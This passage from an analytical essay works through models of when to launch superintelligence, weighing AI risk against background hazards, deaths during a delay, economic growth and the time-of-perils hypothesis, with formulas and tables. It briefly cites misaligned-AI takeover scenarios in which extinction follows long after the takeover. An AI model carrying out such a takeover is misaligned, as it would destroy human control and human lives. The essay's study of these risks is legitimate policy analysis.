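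Suppose that AI risk is 10% now and safety work reduces it by a tenth each year, but that delaying AI means facing one additional danger first, such as nanotechnology. Ord gives 2% to a group of risks that includes nanotechnology, and about two years of safety work would make up for all of it. Participants in the 2008 survey gave nanotechnology weapons 5%, which would take about six and a half years to make up. All of Ord's step risks together, at a little over 8%, would take almost 18 years.

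So the order of arrival could justify launching AI immediately only if the other technology were both dangerous and very close. If it were 20 years away, the better time to launch by the same argument would be in 19 years, after safety work had produced most of its benefit. Bostrom gave no date for nanotechnology, and 23 years later nobody has built the kind he feared.

On Ord's figures, background risk is too low to justify launching now if AI risk is around 10% and research is making reasonable progress. Bostrom came close to this position in *Superintelligence*. The background hazard would have to be twelve times as high as Ord's estimate to justify launching now, and no estimate in Aird's database is close to that.

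### Advocates who doubt the danger or the value of waiting

The other premises do not depend on the background hazard being high, so Ord's table can't refute them.

segyges's *against doom and pause ai* relies on the blog of the AI researcher Beren Millidge for its claim that AI risk is low. Millidge wrote that solving alignment for current language-model agents is "actually fairly straightforward" and that standard research has a good chance of doing it. Because he was writing about current agents, his claim doesn't settle how dangerous a much more capable system would be.

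Even if he is right about later systems, that doesn't obviously favor launching now. If standard research can solve alignment, a year of it should remove a lot of risk, which means a higher γ as well as a lower p. If the AI risk is only 4% but research halves it roughly every 17 months (a γ of 50% a year), the best delay at a background hazard of 0.1% a year is six years. Optimism about alignment research supports launching now only when the research is already finished or makes no difference.

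Barnett relied on low risk too. Commenting on Denkenberger's poll in August 2025, he said he was the voter most favourable to accelerating AI so far. He had chosen "no regulations, no subsidy", and he thought existing AI systems pose risks "comparable to, or less than" those of smartphones. He meant that choice to be temporary, since he expected future systems to be more capable. Once AI agents improve significantly, he would make developers liable for harm and give AI systems economic rights, such as the right to own property.

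Barnett's 4% estimate of extinction risk, if it is also the risk of launching now, isn't low enough on its own to rule out delay. At a background hazard of 0.1% and a γ of 10%, the table gives a best delay of 14 years. His argument depends on his other premise, that delay gains little. With Ord's hazard, a year's delay at 4% breaks even if it removes about 0.087 percentage points, or 1/46 of the risk. Barnett would have to be confident that a year of research removes less than this.

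Others have doubted the value of delay without giving a number. Arepo, another commenter on the poll, was "highly sceptical that we gain much in practice" from forcing AI to slow down. Marcus Abramovitch made a related argument in answer to *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?*, a question posted by Eevee (2024) about an organisation that campaigns for a pause. He argued that nearly all regulation slows AI down and that most of it also provides something else, such as registers of models or tests for dangerous capabilities, while a pause "gets no additional benefit".

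Abramovitch's argument is mainly about which policy to choose. If he is right, a year's delay caused by testing rules is better than one caused by a bare pause, but the value of the year still depends on γ. His argument does not show that γ is low, and good rules might well raise γ.

Another person who answered Eevee would not support a five-year delay that lowered existential risk by only 0.001 percentage points. They would seriously consider one that lowered it by ten points, but thought a reduction that large was implausible. At least one reader replied that ten points was about right.

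At an AI risk of 10%, a five-year delay adds about 0.4 percentage points of risk from Ord's background hazard. A delay that removed only 0.001 points would therefore add about 400 times as much risk as it removed, and even someone who cares only about humanity's long-run survival should reject it. This makes the readers' ethical argument with the writer unnecessary. Some readers thought that anyone who cares about all future generations should accept a tiny reduction in risk, however much is lost in the meantime, and the writer answered that people should discount the distant future a little. A ten-point reduction would be about 25 times the risk added by the delay.

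A participant in the same discussion quoted another of Bostrom's claims from 2003, that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. That figure counts only the value lost by starting later, not the chance that humanity won't survive the wait. Even if natural disasters were the only danger, at Ord's rate of one in a million a year, humanity would have about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting that long. At a background hazard of 0.1% a year, lowering AI risk from 10% to 9% is worth a delay of 11 years.

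The writer who doubted the ten-point reduction also argued that delay postpones benefits. A cure for cancer in five years instead of fifteen would save many lives, and the writer expected AI's main effects to be similarly good. Bostrom's 2026 paper makes a related case from the person-affecting view, on which "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting". Binder's formula cannot be used to test this premise because it gives no weight to people who die of cancer during a delay.

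## What if people who die while waiting count as a cost?

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom counts the ordinary deaths that occur during a delay, which Binder's formula leaves out. He takes the person-affecting view and looks for the launch date that gives people now alive the longest expected life. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects that a safe superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing. So he compares launching it to heart surgery rather than Russian roulette, because the patient may die during the operation but is also in danger without it.

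### Launching now or never

The first version of the model has only two options, an immediate launch and no launch ever. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average, which is roughly the world's life expectancy at birth (73) minus its median age (a little over 30). After a successful launch, Bostrom assumes, everyone would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 1 in 1,400 a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability x, it still raises life expectancy as long as

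(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

and that holds for any x below about 97%.

This figure depends heavily on the assumption that success would reverse ageing. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The figure also applies only to a choice between launching and never launching. Someone who would accept a 90% risk rather than never launch might still much prefer to wait ten years if that lowered the risk to 30%.

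### The formula for the best date

To find the best date, Bostrom lets the risk fall with time, as Binder does. Write m0 for the yearly death rate before launch (1/40, or 2.5%), m1 for the rate after success (1/1,400, or 0.07%), p0 for the risk of launching today and r for the rate at which safety work reduces it. The expected years of life remaining, if launch comes at time t, are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0·t)) / m0 + e^(−m0·t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / m1

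The first term is the years people live before the launch. The second multiplies the chance of still being alive at the launch by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. At the best date another year of waiting gains as much as it loses, so with p as the current risk,

r·p = m0(1 − p) − m1

The left side is the yearly fall in risk. The right side is the chance of dying during the year and so missing a launch that would have worked. The m1 is a small credit for the year of ordinary life that people have while they wait, which is worth 1/1,400 of the life they hope to win. Solving for p gives the launch threshold, and the best date follows from it:

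p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

t* = (1/r) × ln( p0(m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) )

Without the small m1, this is Binder's equation with m0 in place of λ. In Binder's model, only an existential catastrophe can prevent the benefits of the launch. Here, an ordinary death also prevents them for the person who dies, and the 2.5% annual risk of death is 25 times the 0.1% background hazard.

If risk falls by 10% a year, r is 0.105 and the threshold is 0.0243 / 0.1304, or about 19%. Binder's threshold was about 1%. The next table compares the best delays.

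| Risk of launching today | Best delay for humanity's survival (hazard 0.1%) | Best delay for people now alive (death rate 2.5%) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23 years | none |
| 20% | 30 years | 8 months |
| 50% | 39 years | 9.4 years |
| 80% | 44 years | 13.8 years |

At a starting risk of 10%, Binder's planner waits 23 years, while Bostrom's launches at once. At the model's death rate, about 44% of the people alive today die during the wait. Launching at once exposes humanity to a 10% risk, compared with a total of 3.3% if the planner waits.

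As in Binder's model, slow progress can make waiting pointless. If safety improves by 1% a year, the threshold is 69%, so the planner launches immediately even at a 50% risk. (For a 95% starting risk at that rate, the published table gives 14.3 years, the same as for 80%. The formula gives 31 years, so the entry looks like a misprint.)

On this view, the size of the background hazard makes little difference. Adding Ord's 0.091% a year to the death rate raises the threshold only from 18.6% to 19.2%. People who count only those alive today could disagree about engineered pandemics and still agree on a launch date.

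### The death rate is too high for a short delay

Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.8% of eight billion people. His model uses an annual death rate of 2.5%, about three times as high. That constant rate gives the correct average of 40 more years of life, but real deaths cluster in old age, so fewer people die in the first years of a delay than the model implies.

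This makes a large difference for the short delays under discussion. With a death rate of 0.8% and risk falling by 10% a year, the threshold drops from 19% to about 6%. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is about 11 years instead of eight months, or somewhat less, because the death rate of people now alive rises as they age. With a starting risk of 10%, it is more than four years instead of none. Logan Riggs's one-point rule on LessWrong used a death rate of 1%, which was closer to the truth.

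The average also hides a conflict between age groups. Under Bostrom's formula, someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch risk of up to 48%. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has an annual death rate of about 1 in 1,400, the rate Bostrom expects after a successful launch. Waiting a year therefore barely raises their risk of dying, and the launch risk they should accept stays close to zero until they grow older.

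Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor should generally want an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. He thinks the best date moves earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst off (prioritarianism). He rejects the view that life beyond about 70 adds little because the person has already had a full share, which would move the date later. He bases this partly on a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

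### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom then varies the value of a year of life in three ways. The table assumes throughout that risk falls 10% a year. The delays are Bostrom's, and the thresholds follow from his formulas, except for the risk-averse case, where he reports the risk at launch.

| Version of the model | Launch threshold | Best delay from 20% | Best delay from 50% |
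|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 19% | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 3% discount rate | 15% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good after launch | 25% | none | 6.7 years |
| 3% discount, life ten times as good after launch | 32% | none | 4.1 years |
| 3% discount, life twice as good, risk aversion | 18–21% | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A discount rate makes later years count for less, which reduces the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years in present terms, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The limit in the now-or-never model therefore falls from 97% to about 44%. The 97% figure holds only if a year of life in the year 3000 counts as much as next year.

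If life after the launch is also better, people have more to gain from launching early. But even an infinitely good life raises the threshold only to 34%, because people still have to survive the launch to enjoy it. If the difference in quality is large enough, discounting starts to favour an earlier launch, because impatient people dislike waiting for the better life.

Risk aversion here means that extra years matter less to someone who already expects many. Bostrom uses a standard formula in which doubling a lifespan makes it about 1.7 times as valuable. He takes the strength of this effect from health economics studies of how people value ordinary lifespans. No one knows whether that estimate still holds for a choice between 40 years and 1,400.

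Bostrom also varies the death rate. If medicine without superintelligence greatly slowed ageing, far fewer people would die while waiting. In one version with his phases of safety progress, a 50% risk justifies a pause of 1.3 years. If the death rate before launch fell to 1 in 1,400, the justified pause would be 6.3 years, or 14.9 years at a discount rate of 1.5%. Even before such an advance arrived, a launch 50 years away could make sense if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, because most of them would expect to live to see the launch. Bostrom thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if advanced AI is still decades away, but he doesn't estimate its probability.

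### Objections to the premise

Bostrom had planned to analyse timing from the impersonal view as well. In a note at the top of the version he posted online, he wrote that he had set this analysis aside to keep the paper from getting longer, and that it "might never get done".

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, found that choice hard to excuse. He accepts that a safe superintelligence could extend life enormously. But he thinks the paper's stated limits let Bostrom answer objections to the haste it seems to recommend by saying he was only working out what one moral view implies. Häggström holds him responsible for what he published first and what he left for a future that may never come.

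A commenter on the online version made a similar charge, and expected people to quote the paper as a general case for acceleration. Bostrom called that "plausible" and said the same was true of much of his other writing. He wrote that he "would not argue that this is the correct stance", but thought it could be part of a more complicated and more plausible moral view, and so worth analysing separately. This is a reasonable defence of the mathematics but a weaker one of the presentation, since the abstract opens with the comparison to surgery before mentioning the person-affecting premise.

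Häggström's second objection is that the model counts people's well-being but leaves out most of what they want. Many people care about future generations, for instance, but Bostrom discusses only concern for others now alive. Grandparents might accept a later launch for their grandchildren's sake, and young people might accept an earlier one for their grandparents' sake. Bostrom thinks these preferences roughly cancel. Häggström guesses that most ordinary people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but if he is even roughly right, Bostrom's adjustment for risk aversion is much too mild.

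He also complains that the model's best choice is sometimes to launch immediately at a 95% risk. This is true only if waiting brings no safety progress and the planner doesn't discount the future. With a 3% discount rate and no progress, Bostrom's planner would never launch at a risk of 50% or more unless life afterwards was also much better.

The third objection is about consent, which Bostrom does not mention in his paper. Häggström would want a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone launches a superintelligence. When the online commenter complained that a social planner seemed to be deciding on the patient's behalf, Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis can inform the decision whoever makes it. But a heart patient who chooses surgery risks only their own life, while a launch would expose everyone to the same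 risk. A person with ten years left might sensibly accept a 48% risk, while a healthy 20-year-old might accept almost none.

Another commenter compared the person-affecting view to the reasoning of someone who would let others die to avoid dying. The commenter wrote that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have risked everything for a very slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have gone extinct long ago. Bostrom answered that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and often borrow at the expense of the next generation. The commenter agreed that they don't weigh future people equally, but said this was far from being indifferent to extinction. The commenter seems right, since even a government that neglects future people gives them some weight, while the model gives them none.

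### Would the planner keep postponing?

Another objection is that a planner who counts only the living would postpone the launch forever. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average, and the planner calculates that the best wait is three years. A year later, the people then alive also have 40 years left on average, so, on this argument, the best wait is still three years, and the same happens every year after that.

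In the basic model this is a mistake. The threshold is still 19%, but a year of safety work has brought the risk closer to it, so the planner waits two more years and launches on the date originally chosen.

The objection is stronger against the risk-averse version. If a 50% risk falls by 0.1% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's table is 1.9 years, after which the risk is still 49.9%. A planner who then repeated the calculation from scratch, ignoring the years people had enjoyed during the wait, would get almost 1.9 years again. If the risk fell by 10% a year instead, it would soon be low enough for the planner to stop waiting.

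Bostrom worries about endless postponement for other reasons. People dislike immediate dangers far more than distant ones, so on launch day they may decide to wait a little longer, and do the same on the next launch day. The people in charge at any given time may also be neither very old nor very sick, so each new group would have its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he worries more if one dominant company or an international body controls the timing.

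### How many people would die?

The probability in the model is the chance that AI kills everyone. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, so the highest tolerable chance of misalignment could be above 97%, "plausibly as high as 100%". More generally, he lets the probability stand for the expected share of the population that dies.

If a misaligned launch killed half of humanity on average, the 19% threshold would correspond to about a 37% chance of misalignment. This assumes that the survivors still get their 1,400 good years, which seems unlikely under a system that has killed four billion people. A misaligned system might also leave people alive in conditions worse than death, an outcome the model cannot represent.

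One reader treated the probability as a share of deaths and raised a more serious objection. In the now-or-never model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is equivalent to a certainty that 97% of people die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find the certain outcome monstrous, and anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should think the gamble is worse, because the certain outcome leaves 240 million people who could rebuild. So it is hard to see why anyone should accept the gamble.

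In reply, Bostrom said that the 97% figure marks only where life expectancy rises, and that he never called such a risk acceptable. He also thought that killing people at random might be morally different from letting technology go ahead, even if the expected results were the same. The first reply only partly defends the timing model. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year, the model's planner launches after about nine years, at a 32% risk. The corresponding deal would kill about 2.6 billion people to benefit the rest.

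### What the same author concluded in 2003

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom counted everyone who might ever live. The paper opens by describing unused starlight and energy vanishing into black holes, energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. Every year of delay wastes more of it, which sounds like an argument for haste.

His conclusion was nearly the opposite. A delay loses only the first part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction loses all of it. One percent of a billion-year future is 10 million years, so he calculated that reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

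The 2003 argument and the 2026 model don't contradict each other, because they answer different questions.

### When the forgone good is economic growth

Delay could also slow economic growth, and some economists have studied how much extinction risk is worth accepting for growth. Chad Jones did so in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). Houlden (2024) summarised and extended his model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*.

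In Jones's simplest version, society switches AI on for some number of years and then shuts it down. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g and there is a yearly chance δ of extinction. Surveys suggest that Americans value an extra year of life at about six times average yearly consumption. As people get richer, more consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so this multiple rises. Society should run the AI until

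value of a year of life (in years of consumption) = g / δ

With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, society should stop using AI once a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. With a 2% risk, that threshold falls to five. A year of life is already worth six years of consumption today, so society should never start.

How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a curvature parameter. The next table shows the result for three values of this parameter, assuming 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. The last column gives the one-off risk worth taking for unlimited wealth if the alternative is consuming at today's level forever.

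| Curvature | Years of running AI | Consumption at the end | Total extinction risk | Risk worth taking for unlimited wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% | anything short of certain extinction |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times today's | 4.4% | 14% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times today's | 2.4% | 8% |

With a curvature of 1, happiness rises without limit as people get richer. With a curvature of 2 or 3, happiness has a ceiling that people in rich countries are already fairly near, so even infinite wealth isn't worth a large risk.

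The benefit of longer lives has no such ceiling in Jones's model. Houlden explains that extra people and extinction risk are both measured by how many people exist, so lives gained directly offset lives lost to extinction. According to Bostrom, Jones found that society should tolerate much more risk if AI also reduces death rates. So the argument for speed is much stronger when AI mainly keeps people alive than when it mainly makes them richer.

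Houlden first allowed for 2% yearly growth without AI. This shortened the best period for running AI, from 37 years to 15 in one case and to zero in another. He then modelled a six-month pause that cuts the yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming 30% growth while AI runs. In most cases the pause made people worse off because it postponed the growth. It helped only if extra consumption kept much of its value and either the discount rate was low or the pause cut the risk to 0.9%. The largest gain was about 3.3% of the value of the future, and losses were around 0.4%.

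People who care less about extra wealth are less willing to wait for it, which may be surprising. They would run the AI for only a few years, so they face little total risk and a safer AI gains them little.

When Houlden let society choose the length of the pause, the best pause was often zero, though it was 5 years in one case and 13 in another. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code behind these results and said the corrected code gives non-zero pauses for some settings. The individual lengths therefore deserve little weight. He also warned against taking his numbers too literally.

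### How far the moral premise moves the break-even

To compare the different views, suppose a delay cuts the launch risk from 10% to 9%. The table gives the longest delay worth accepting under each view.

| What counts | Longest acceptable delay |
|---|---|
| Years of life of people now alive, at the model's death rate of 2.5% | about 5 months |
| The same, at the actual death rate of about 0.8% | about 19 months |
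| Humanity's survival, at a background hazard of 0.1% | 11 years |
| The length of humanity's future, ignoring risk during the wait | more than 10 million years |

The result depends most on whether future people count. If risk falls 10% a year, leaving them out raises the launch threshold from about 1% to 19% and, if the risk today is 20%, shortens the best delay from 30 years to eight months. Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion move the threshold only between 15% and 32%. Using the actual death rate lowers it to about 6%, which is most of the way back to Binder's roughly 1% in percentage points but still about six times as high.

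Few people hold either view in its pure form, and even a small concern for future generations changes the person-affecting answer a lot. One reader suggested letting people give up a tenth of their expected remaining life for the sake of everyone who comes after. From a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they could then wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%. The wait can be this much longer because the first years of extra delay shorten expected life only slightly.

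The two pure views also agree more often than the argument between their supporters suggests. At that rate of safety progress, both recommend waiting if the launch risk is above 19% and launching if it is below 1%. McAleese's 50% and Greenblatt's 30% are above 19%, so both can decide to wait without settling whether future people count. The views disagree at Ord's 10%, so someone who shares his estimate has to settle that question first.

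## What if the background risk changes, or AI does not end it?

Binder's launch threshold assumes that a successful launch permanently ends the background hazard, and that the hazard stays constant until then. The first assumption favours launching sooner. The hazard may also not stay constant, since it may rise as biotechnology improves or fall as governments get better at prevention.

### If AI removes only part of the danger

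Suppose a successful launch removes a share φ (phi) of the background hazard. The hazard is λ a year before the launch and (1 − φ)λ a year afterwards. For a launch in year T, the chance that humanity survives to some distant year H is

V(T) = e^(−λT) × (1 − p(T)) × e^(−(1 − φ)λ(H − T))

The three factors are the chances of surviving the wait, the launch and the years after it. Collecting the terms that contain T gives

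V(T) = e^(−(1 − φ)λH) × e^(−φλT) × (1 − p(T))

The first factor is the same for every launch date. The rest is Binder's formula with φλ in place of λ, so another year of delay is worthwhile as long as

yearly fall in p > φλ(1 − p)

and the launch threshold becomes p* = φλ / (φλ + γ). Humanity faces the leftover hazard every year whether or not AI has arrived, so waiting does not add to it.

Ord's list gives some idea of plausible values for φ. An AI that removed every danger on the list except the unforeseen ones would remove about 63% of the hazard, while one that removed only engineered pandemics would remove about 37%. The table applies these shares to the standard example (a 10% launch risk falling by 10% a year, with a hazard of 0.1%).

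| Share of hazard removed (φ) | Survival lost by waiting the first year | Launch threshold | Best delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.09 points | 1.0% | 23 years |
| 63% | 0.06 points | 0.6% | 28 years |
| 37% | 0.03 points | 0.4% | 33 years |
| 10% | 0.01 points | 0.1% | 46 years |
| 0% | none | 0% | no launch |

In every row, the first year of safety work removes about one percentage point of launch risk. So φ hardly affects the decision to wait one year, but it matters a lot for a wait of thirty. If φ is zero, waiting does not lower humanity's chance of survival, and the only reasons to launch are benefits such as longer lives and greater wealth. If widespread access to advanced AI made pandemics or wars more likely, φ would be negative, and delay would improve humanity's odds of survival even without safety progress.

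The discount applies only if the launch date doesn't affect when the remaining danger ends. If an aligned AI needs 50 years after launch to make the world safe, a year's delay pushes the end of the danger back by a year, and the loss is the full λ(1 − p), as in Binder's model.

Partial removal also weakens the argument that even a very dangerous launch is better than never launching. At a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, humanity can expect about 1,000 more years without AI. A successful launch that removes 37% of the hazard extends this to about 1,590 years, but if the launch has a 50% chance of failing, the expected future is only about 790 years. By this measure, launching is better than never launching only if p is below φ. Someone who accepts McAleese's 50% risk would need to believe that AI would remove more than half of the other dangers to prefer an immediate launch to none. Under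 this measure, the threshold for the best launch date becomes φλ/(λ + γ), which is almost unchanged when λ is much smaller than γ.

### The time of perils

The premise that AI ends the background hazard is a version of the time of perils hypothesis. On this view, existential risk is high now and will stay high for a few centuries, but will drop to a low level if humanity survives them. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this hypothesis is probably false, and that the case for treating existential risk as overwhelmingly important depends on it.

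He first assumes the risk never falls. If it is 20% every century, the expected future is worth only about four centuries of life at today's value, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth a tenth of a century. If the danger lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to 0.01% a century, the same cut is worth about 160 centuries. If the danger lasts 50 centuries, the cut is again worth only a tenth of a century, because humanity is unlikely to survive until the risk drops.

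People who think the risk is high now usually blame powerful new technologies. Thorstad points out that future technologies will be more powerful still, so the same reasoning suggests that risk will rise. He considers three reasons to expect risk to fall and finds none of them strong enough. The first is that humanity may grow wiser, but a more united world would multiply the incentive to reduce risk by at most 20, since several countries already contain 5% of the world's people. The second is that humanity may settle other planets, but this would help mainly against natural disasters, which account for about 0.2% of the hazard on Ord's figures. The third, which he considers the best, is that richer societies spend more on safety.

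Thorstad set aside a fourth reason, that AI itself will end the danger, because he thought it raised too many questions for one paper. His critique therefore doesn't refute Binder's assumption. But it makes AI more important to the argument, because if wisdom, wealth and space settlement can't bring the hazard close to zero, only AI could.

The fall he asks for, from 0.1% a year to 0.01% a century, would remove 99.9% of the hazard. But in the standard example, the best delay is 23 years with a φ of 99.9% and 24 years with a φ of 90%. Raising φ from 90% to 99.9% greatly lengthens humanity's expected future but barely changes the best launch date.

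The same holds for Thorstad's later complaint that estimates of the value of reducing one risk often ignore all the others. *Summary*, a digest of his paper *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, explains that preventing a biological catastrophe is worth less if something else is likely to destroy humanity soon afterwards. In the timing formula, the leftover hazard reduces the gain and the loss from waiting by the same proportion, so it changes the break-even point only through φ.

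Carl Shulman makes the case for a φ near one, and the EA Forum's *Time of perils* lists his reasons. He expects the rate of existential catastrophe to approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. He argues that aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and "many other things", and that AI police systems could enforce bans on weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. His other reasons include cheap detection and sterilisation of germs, and local production that can recover from disruption. Some of these protections might arrive without superintelligence. The background hazard would then fall during a delay, leaving less for the launch to remove.

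An AI that enforces treaties on every government would need extraordinary power. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad doubts that self-improving AI will advance fast enough for one system to dominate the world. Slower progress would give competitors time to catch up and people time to react. He uses this to question whether AI could destroy humanity, but it is also a reason to doubt that AI could protect humanity, since an AI too weak to seize control from the nuclear powers is probably also too weak to disarm them.

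A low p and a low φ may often go together. With a starting risk of 1%, lowering φ from 100% to 10% lengthens the best delay in the standard example from about five weeks to 23 years. People who expect AI to be a fairly ordinary technology can't argue for hurrying because it is safe while also assuming it will end every other danger.

Danger can also remain after a launch that seems to have gone well. In some of the misaligned AI scenarios in *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026), extinction comes long after the takeover, either because risk has been building up unnoticed or because the AI gains a new ability. A planner should count such delayed failures in p. If p covers only the first weeks after launch, the launch date the model gives will be too early.

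### When the hazard rises

Suppose instead that success does end the hazard, but the hazard grows in the meantime. If it starts at 0.1% a year and doubles every ten years, then

λ(t) = 0.001 × 2^(t/10)

The planner now waits until γp, the launch risk that another year of research removes, equals λ(t)(1 − p), the chance of survival lost to the background hazard in that year. After ten years, these are 0.37 and 0.19 percentage points. They become equal after about 14 years, when the launch risk has fallen to 2.5%.

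| Background hazard, starting at 0.1% a year | Best delay | Launch risk at the best date | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves every 10 years | 75 years | almost 0 | 1.4% |
| Constant | 23 years | 1.0% | 3.3% |
| Doubles every 35 years | 19 years | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| Doubles every 20 years | 17 years | 1.8% | 4.1% |
| Doubles every 10 years | 14 years | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Doubles every 5 years | 10 years | 3.7% | 5.7% |

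A rising background hazard justifies an earlier launch, but still only after the first few years of safety work. Even when the hazard doubles every five years, the best delay is a decade. If it doubles every ten years, waiting 23 years gives a total risk of about 6.5%, compared with 4.7% for the best delay and 10% for launching at once.

The doubling can't continue for long. After 50 years the hazard would be 3.2% a year, and after a century the formula would give more than one catastrophe a year.

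The best delay also depends on whether the paths being compared share the same starting hazard or the same total for the century. The table starts each path at 0.1% a year, but that is roughly Ord's average for the century, and today's hazard is probably lower. If the hazard doubles every 20 years and adds up to the same century total as a constant 0.1%, it starts at only about 0.011% a year, and the best delay is 33 years, ten years longer than with a constant hazard. The belief that biotechnology is becoming more dangerous therefore supports a shorter delay only if the hazard is already high or will rise steeply within the next decade or two.

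### Would faster technology make the world safer?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, take a different approach. In their simplest model, the hazard depends on how advanced technology is and not on the date. Humanity passes through a series of technology levels, some more dangerous than others, and the total hazard is the sum over all levels of

hazard at that level × time spent at that level

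Faster progress reduces the second term by shortening dangerous stages. If a stage carries a 0.2% risk of catastrophe each year and lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 9.5%. If technology moves twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the total risk is about 4.9%. Acceleration can look reckless at the time because the yearly risk may rise sooner, but humanity has to pass through each stage anyway.

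The argument works only if the later stages become safe quickly enough for the total hazard to be finite. If they don't, catastrophe is certain and a temporary burst of progress makes no difference. Stopping progress does not help either, because the hazard would then never fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to 1924. The hazard might fall at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and the dangers of biotechnology again.

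To explain why later stages might be safe, they add a policymaker who can give up some consumption to reduce risk. If A is the technology level and x is the share of possible consumption that people keep, the hazard is proportional to

A^α × x^β

with β larger than α, so that a richer society can lower the hazard without becoming poorer than before. At first people value extra consumption so much that they accept new risks. As they get richer, they value survival more relative to consumption, as in Jones's model, and spend more on safety. The hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. It falls fast enough to allow long-run survival only if the value of extra consumption declines quickly, with a curvature above one in the sense used for Jones's model.

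In their illustration, the hazard is 0.1% a year today, rises by 2% a year (which doubles it every 35 years) and starts to fall in about 25 years. This gives humanity about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. A sudden ten-year leap in all technology would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

If this path described the world without advanced AI, never launching would leave a 65% chance of long-run survival instead of none, and launching would be worse if its risk were above 35%. This is only a rough reading, because AI is one of the technologies in the model.

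Thorstad criticised an earlier version of this argument, which Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. He objected that it tied the hazard to consumption, while most people who worry about engineered pandemics and AI think the danger comes from technology. The 2024 model ties the hazard to technology directly, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers the objection. Thorstad also objected that governments don't set safety policy optimally. Safety is a global public good, so each country prefers to leave it to the others, and election cycles discourage long-term spending. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result.

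### Why the result does not carry over to AI alone

Delaying AI is different from slowing all technology. If AI arrives ten years later while biology advances at its usual pace, humanity spends no more time at each level of biotechnology than it would without the delay. It loses only the protection AI would have given, which the break-even model already counts as φλ.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner show how much this difference can matter. They suppose that the hazard is A × x, where A is the level of technology and x is a factor that shrinks as safety improves, on the fixed schedule x = 1/(1 + t)². If technology grows as the square root of 1 + t, the total hazard over all time is 2 and humanity has about a 14% chance of surviving forever. If technology grows faster, as (1 + t)^1.5, but safety improves no faster than before, the total hazard is infinite and the chance is zero.

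Alignment research resembles the safety factor in this example. If it takes a fixed number of years, launching AI sooner means launching with less of it done. The example no longer applies if faster AI speeds up alignment research equally, so the dispute again depends on γ.

Even if delaying AI did slow all technology, the loss would be modest on these models' figures. A ten-year standstill would keep the hazard at 0.1% a year for an extra decade, which multiplies the chance of survival by 0.99. In the standard example, ten years of safety work cut the launch risk from 10% to 3.7%, which multiplies the chance of survival by 1.07. This comparison assumes that alignment research could continue during the standstill, but a halt to all technology would probably prevent it.

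In slides for a January 2025 talk, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) list three beliefs that together would commit someone who cares only about survival to faster AI development. The first is that AI speeds up technology in all areas. The second is that the hazard depends mainly on the level of technology, or does not grow much faster than in proportion to the speed of development. The third is that policymakers balance consumption against safety optimally. Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that the result does not apply to a targeted slowing of some sectors of AI, or to how strictly to regulate deployment. Bostrom's pause between building a system and releasing it widely is a delay in deployment, so it falls outside their argument.

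### When the danger comes from the experiment itself

A hazard that depends on the level of technology is a state risk. For transition risks, such as the launch of a superintelligence, Trammell and Aschenbrenner model the hazard as depending on the speed of development raised to a power ζ (zeta).

If ζ is 1 and policy doesn't change, the speed of development has no effect on total risk. Each new technology is like a trigger pull in Russian roulette, equally dangerous whether it comes this year or next. Faster development raises the risk per year but reduces the number of years in proportion. If ζ is above 1, rushing makes each step more dangerous. With ζ at 2, developing the same technologies at half the speed halves the total hazard. If ζ is below 1, faster development lowers total risk.

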